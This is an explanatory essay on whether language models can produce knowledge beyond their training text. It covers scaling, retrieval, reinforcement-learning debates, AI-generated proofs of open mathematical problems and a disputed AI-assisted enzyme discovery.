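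*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2 fell steadily from popular subjects to obscure ones. Even on popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48 per cent of general questions correctly. Size still matters for newer models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured a gain of 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, raising a model's score from 40 to 85 per cent would take a thousand times as many parameters.

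Giving the model a search engine is far cheaper. The model can use a fact from a page it has just read without having seen that fact in training or stored it in its parameters, and anyone can correct the page without retraining the model. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying relevant documents made accuracy depend less on what was in the training data. The model still has to search for the right thing and judge what it finds, and each page it reads adds to the cost of the answer. Search also can't find what nobody has written down.

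### The argument for a ceiling

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Jacob Browning and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argue that this last limit is fundamental, and that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding. They reject the old philosophical assumption that knowing something means thinking the right sentence, in a passage quoted in the blog post *ai and limits of language* (2022). A baker can feel when dough is ready, for instance, but a recipe conveys little of that feeling. LeCun has kept this view, saying in an April 2026 lecture that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

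The way models learn also seems to support a ceiling. Pre-training lowers the loss, which is lowest when the model's predictions match how often people write each continuation. If 60 per cent of the people who write about a question get it right, a model that imitates them perfectly and samples its answers in the same proportions will also be right 60 per cent of the time.

But instead of answering at random, the imitator can always give its most probable answer, which works like a vote among the writers. If three writers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With eleven writers, that rises to 92 per cent. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). Models trained on games between players rated at most 1,000 played at about 1,500 when they strongly favoured their most probable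 moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the team attributed to less varied games. Voting also fails when most writers make the same mistake, and it can't supply observations that nobody has made.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a different reply in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trying out steps in proof-checking software. The software's results provided information that no human text contained. Browning and LeCun's argument is about systems trained only on words, so it does not directly apply here. Outside mathematics and programming, though,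 such checks are often slow or unreliable.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Even with a checker, reinforcement learning might only bring out what the model had learned in pre-training. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave pre-trained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted the problems each solved at least once. The reinforcement-trained versions did much better with a single attempt. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the pre-trained models caught up and then solved more.

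For example, training might make a model much better at problem A but cause it to stop using the unusual approach that sometimes solved problem B.

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but do not give it new ones and may narrow the range of solutions it can find.

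Critics objected to the way Yue's team counted successes. Answers in one of the school competitions the team used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the reinforcement-trained model then stayed ahead of the original however many attempts both had. But Wen's team relied on another model to judge the reasoning, and Yue's team had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid solutions by the original models.

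Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, they trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on the tasks where the original had been weakest.

The dispute depends partly on what it means to say that a model "could already" solve a problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including any correct proof short enough to write out. If its chance of writing a proof is one in a billion, nobody is likely to see it. Training that raises the chance to one half creates a new ability in practice, even though formally it only changes probabilities. Yue's result still matters to developers because it suggests that short training runs depend heavily on how good the pre-trained model is.

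### Solving open problems in mathematics

A model can't copy a solution that nobody has written down, but a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

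*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026), a much more careful benchmark, used 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open that August. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000.

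These scores may understate what models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Two of Astra's five solutions contradict what Erdős expected. In problem 1, he asked about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. He conjectured that in a set of $n$ numbers, the largest can't be smaller than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that the largest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $2^n$ if $n$ is large enough. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have tried to prove the conjecture and failed.

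Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments, and problem 126 in all four, so its successes were not all luck. These results fit the view that training has made such solutions reliable, but they can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need access to the pre-trained version of Astra to test whether it could find the same proofs in a thousand attempts.

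Adamczewski and Bloom warn that "a small tweak of existing methods" may solve an open problem, so a new theorem need not contain a new idea. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from manuscripts OpenAI released that month.

### How much of OpenAI's mathematics is correct?

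On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced publishable results on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI claims that 63 per cent of the 372 groups fully solve the problem posed and another 27 per cent solve special cases.

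About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. The other results, more than 200, depend on human checking. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Checking will be slow because some manuscripts are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

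Leech and colleagues reported that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in Lean match the original problems. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not match the published paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof is a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

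Two later results have had more checking. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether a theory used throughout particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after comparing its Lean version with the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He sees no such groundwork for the second half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

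On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians checked all 17 million lines of the Lean proof with several programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

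Alpöge's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes something closer to a new connection. The argument derives from an older one by Stepanov for a related problem. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simple case and guided the work towards the full problem, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that a model's knowledge is limited to what existing text contains. They also suggest that models still rely on methods that people wrote down, so Witten could be right that a problem without such groundwork will take much longer. But such predictions have a poor record. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

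Researchers can't use mathematics to test Browning and LeCun's point about unwritten skill, because a proof depends only on its axioms and the rules of logic, which people have written down. Checking a proof also doesn't require a sense of touch.

### The disputed enzyme

Biology is a harder test, because a claim about an enzyme has to match what happens in a cell. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how the company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual candidate.

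Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

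Whether Mestre was first matters for scientific credit, but not for whether a model can go beyond what people have written. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude found something that no published text described, even though a team in Copenhagen had found it earlier. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude may have repeated what he told it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without Anthropic's training data and the exact prompts, which the company has not described.

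Even on Anthropic's account, the new information came from people who had collected DNA from the sea, soil and other habitats. Claude found a pattern in their measurements. Laboratory experiments are still needed to establish what the viral sequences do and whether they could be used, like CRISPR, to edit genes.
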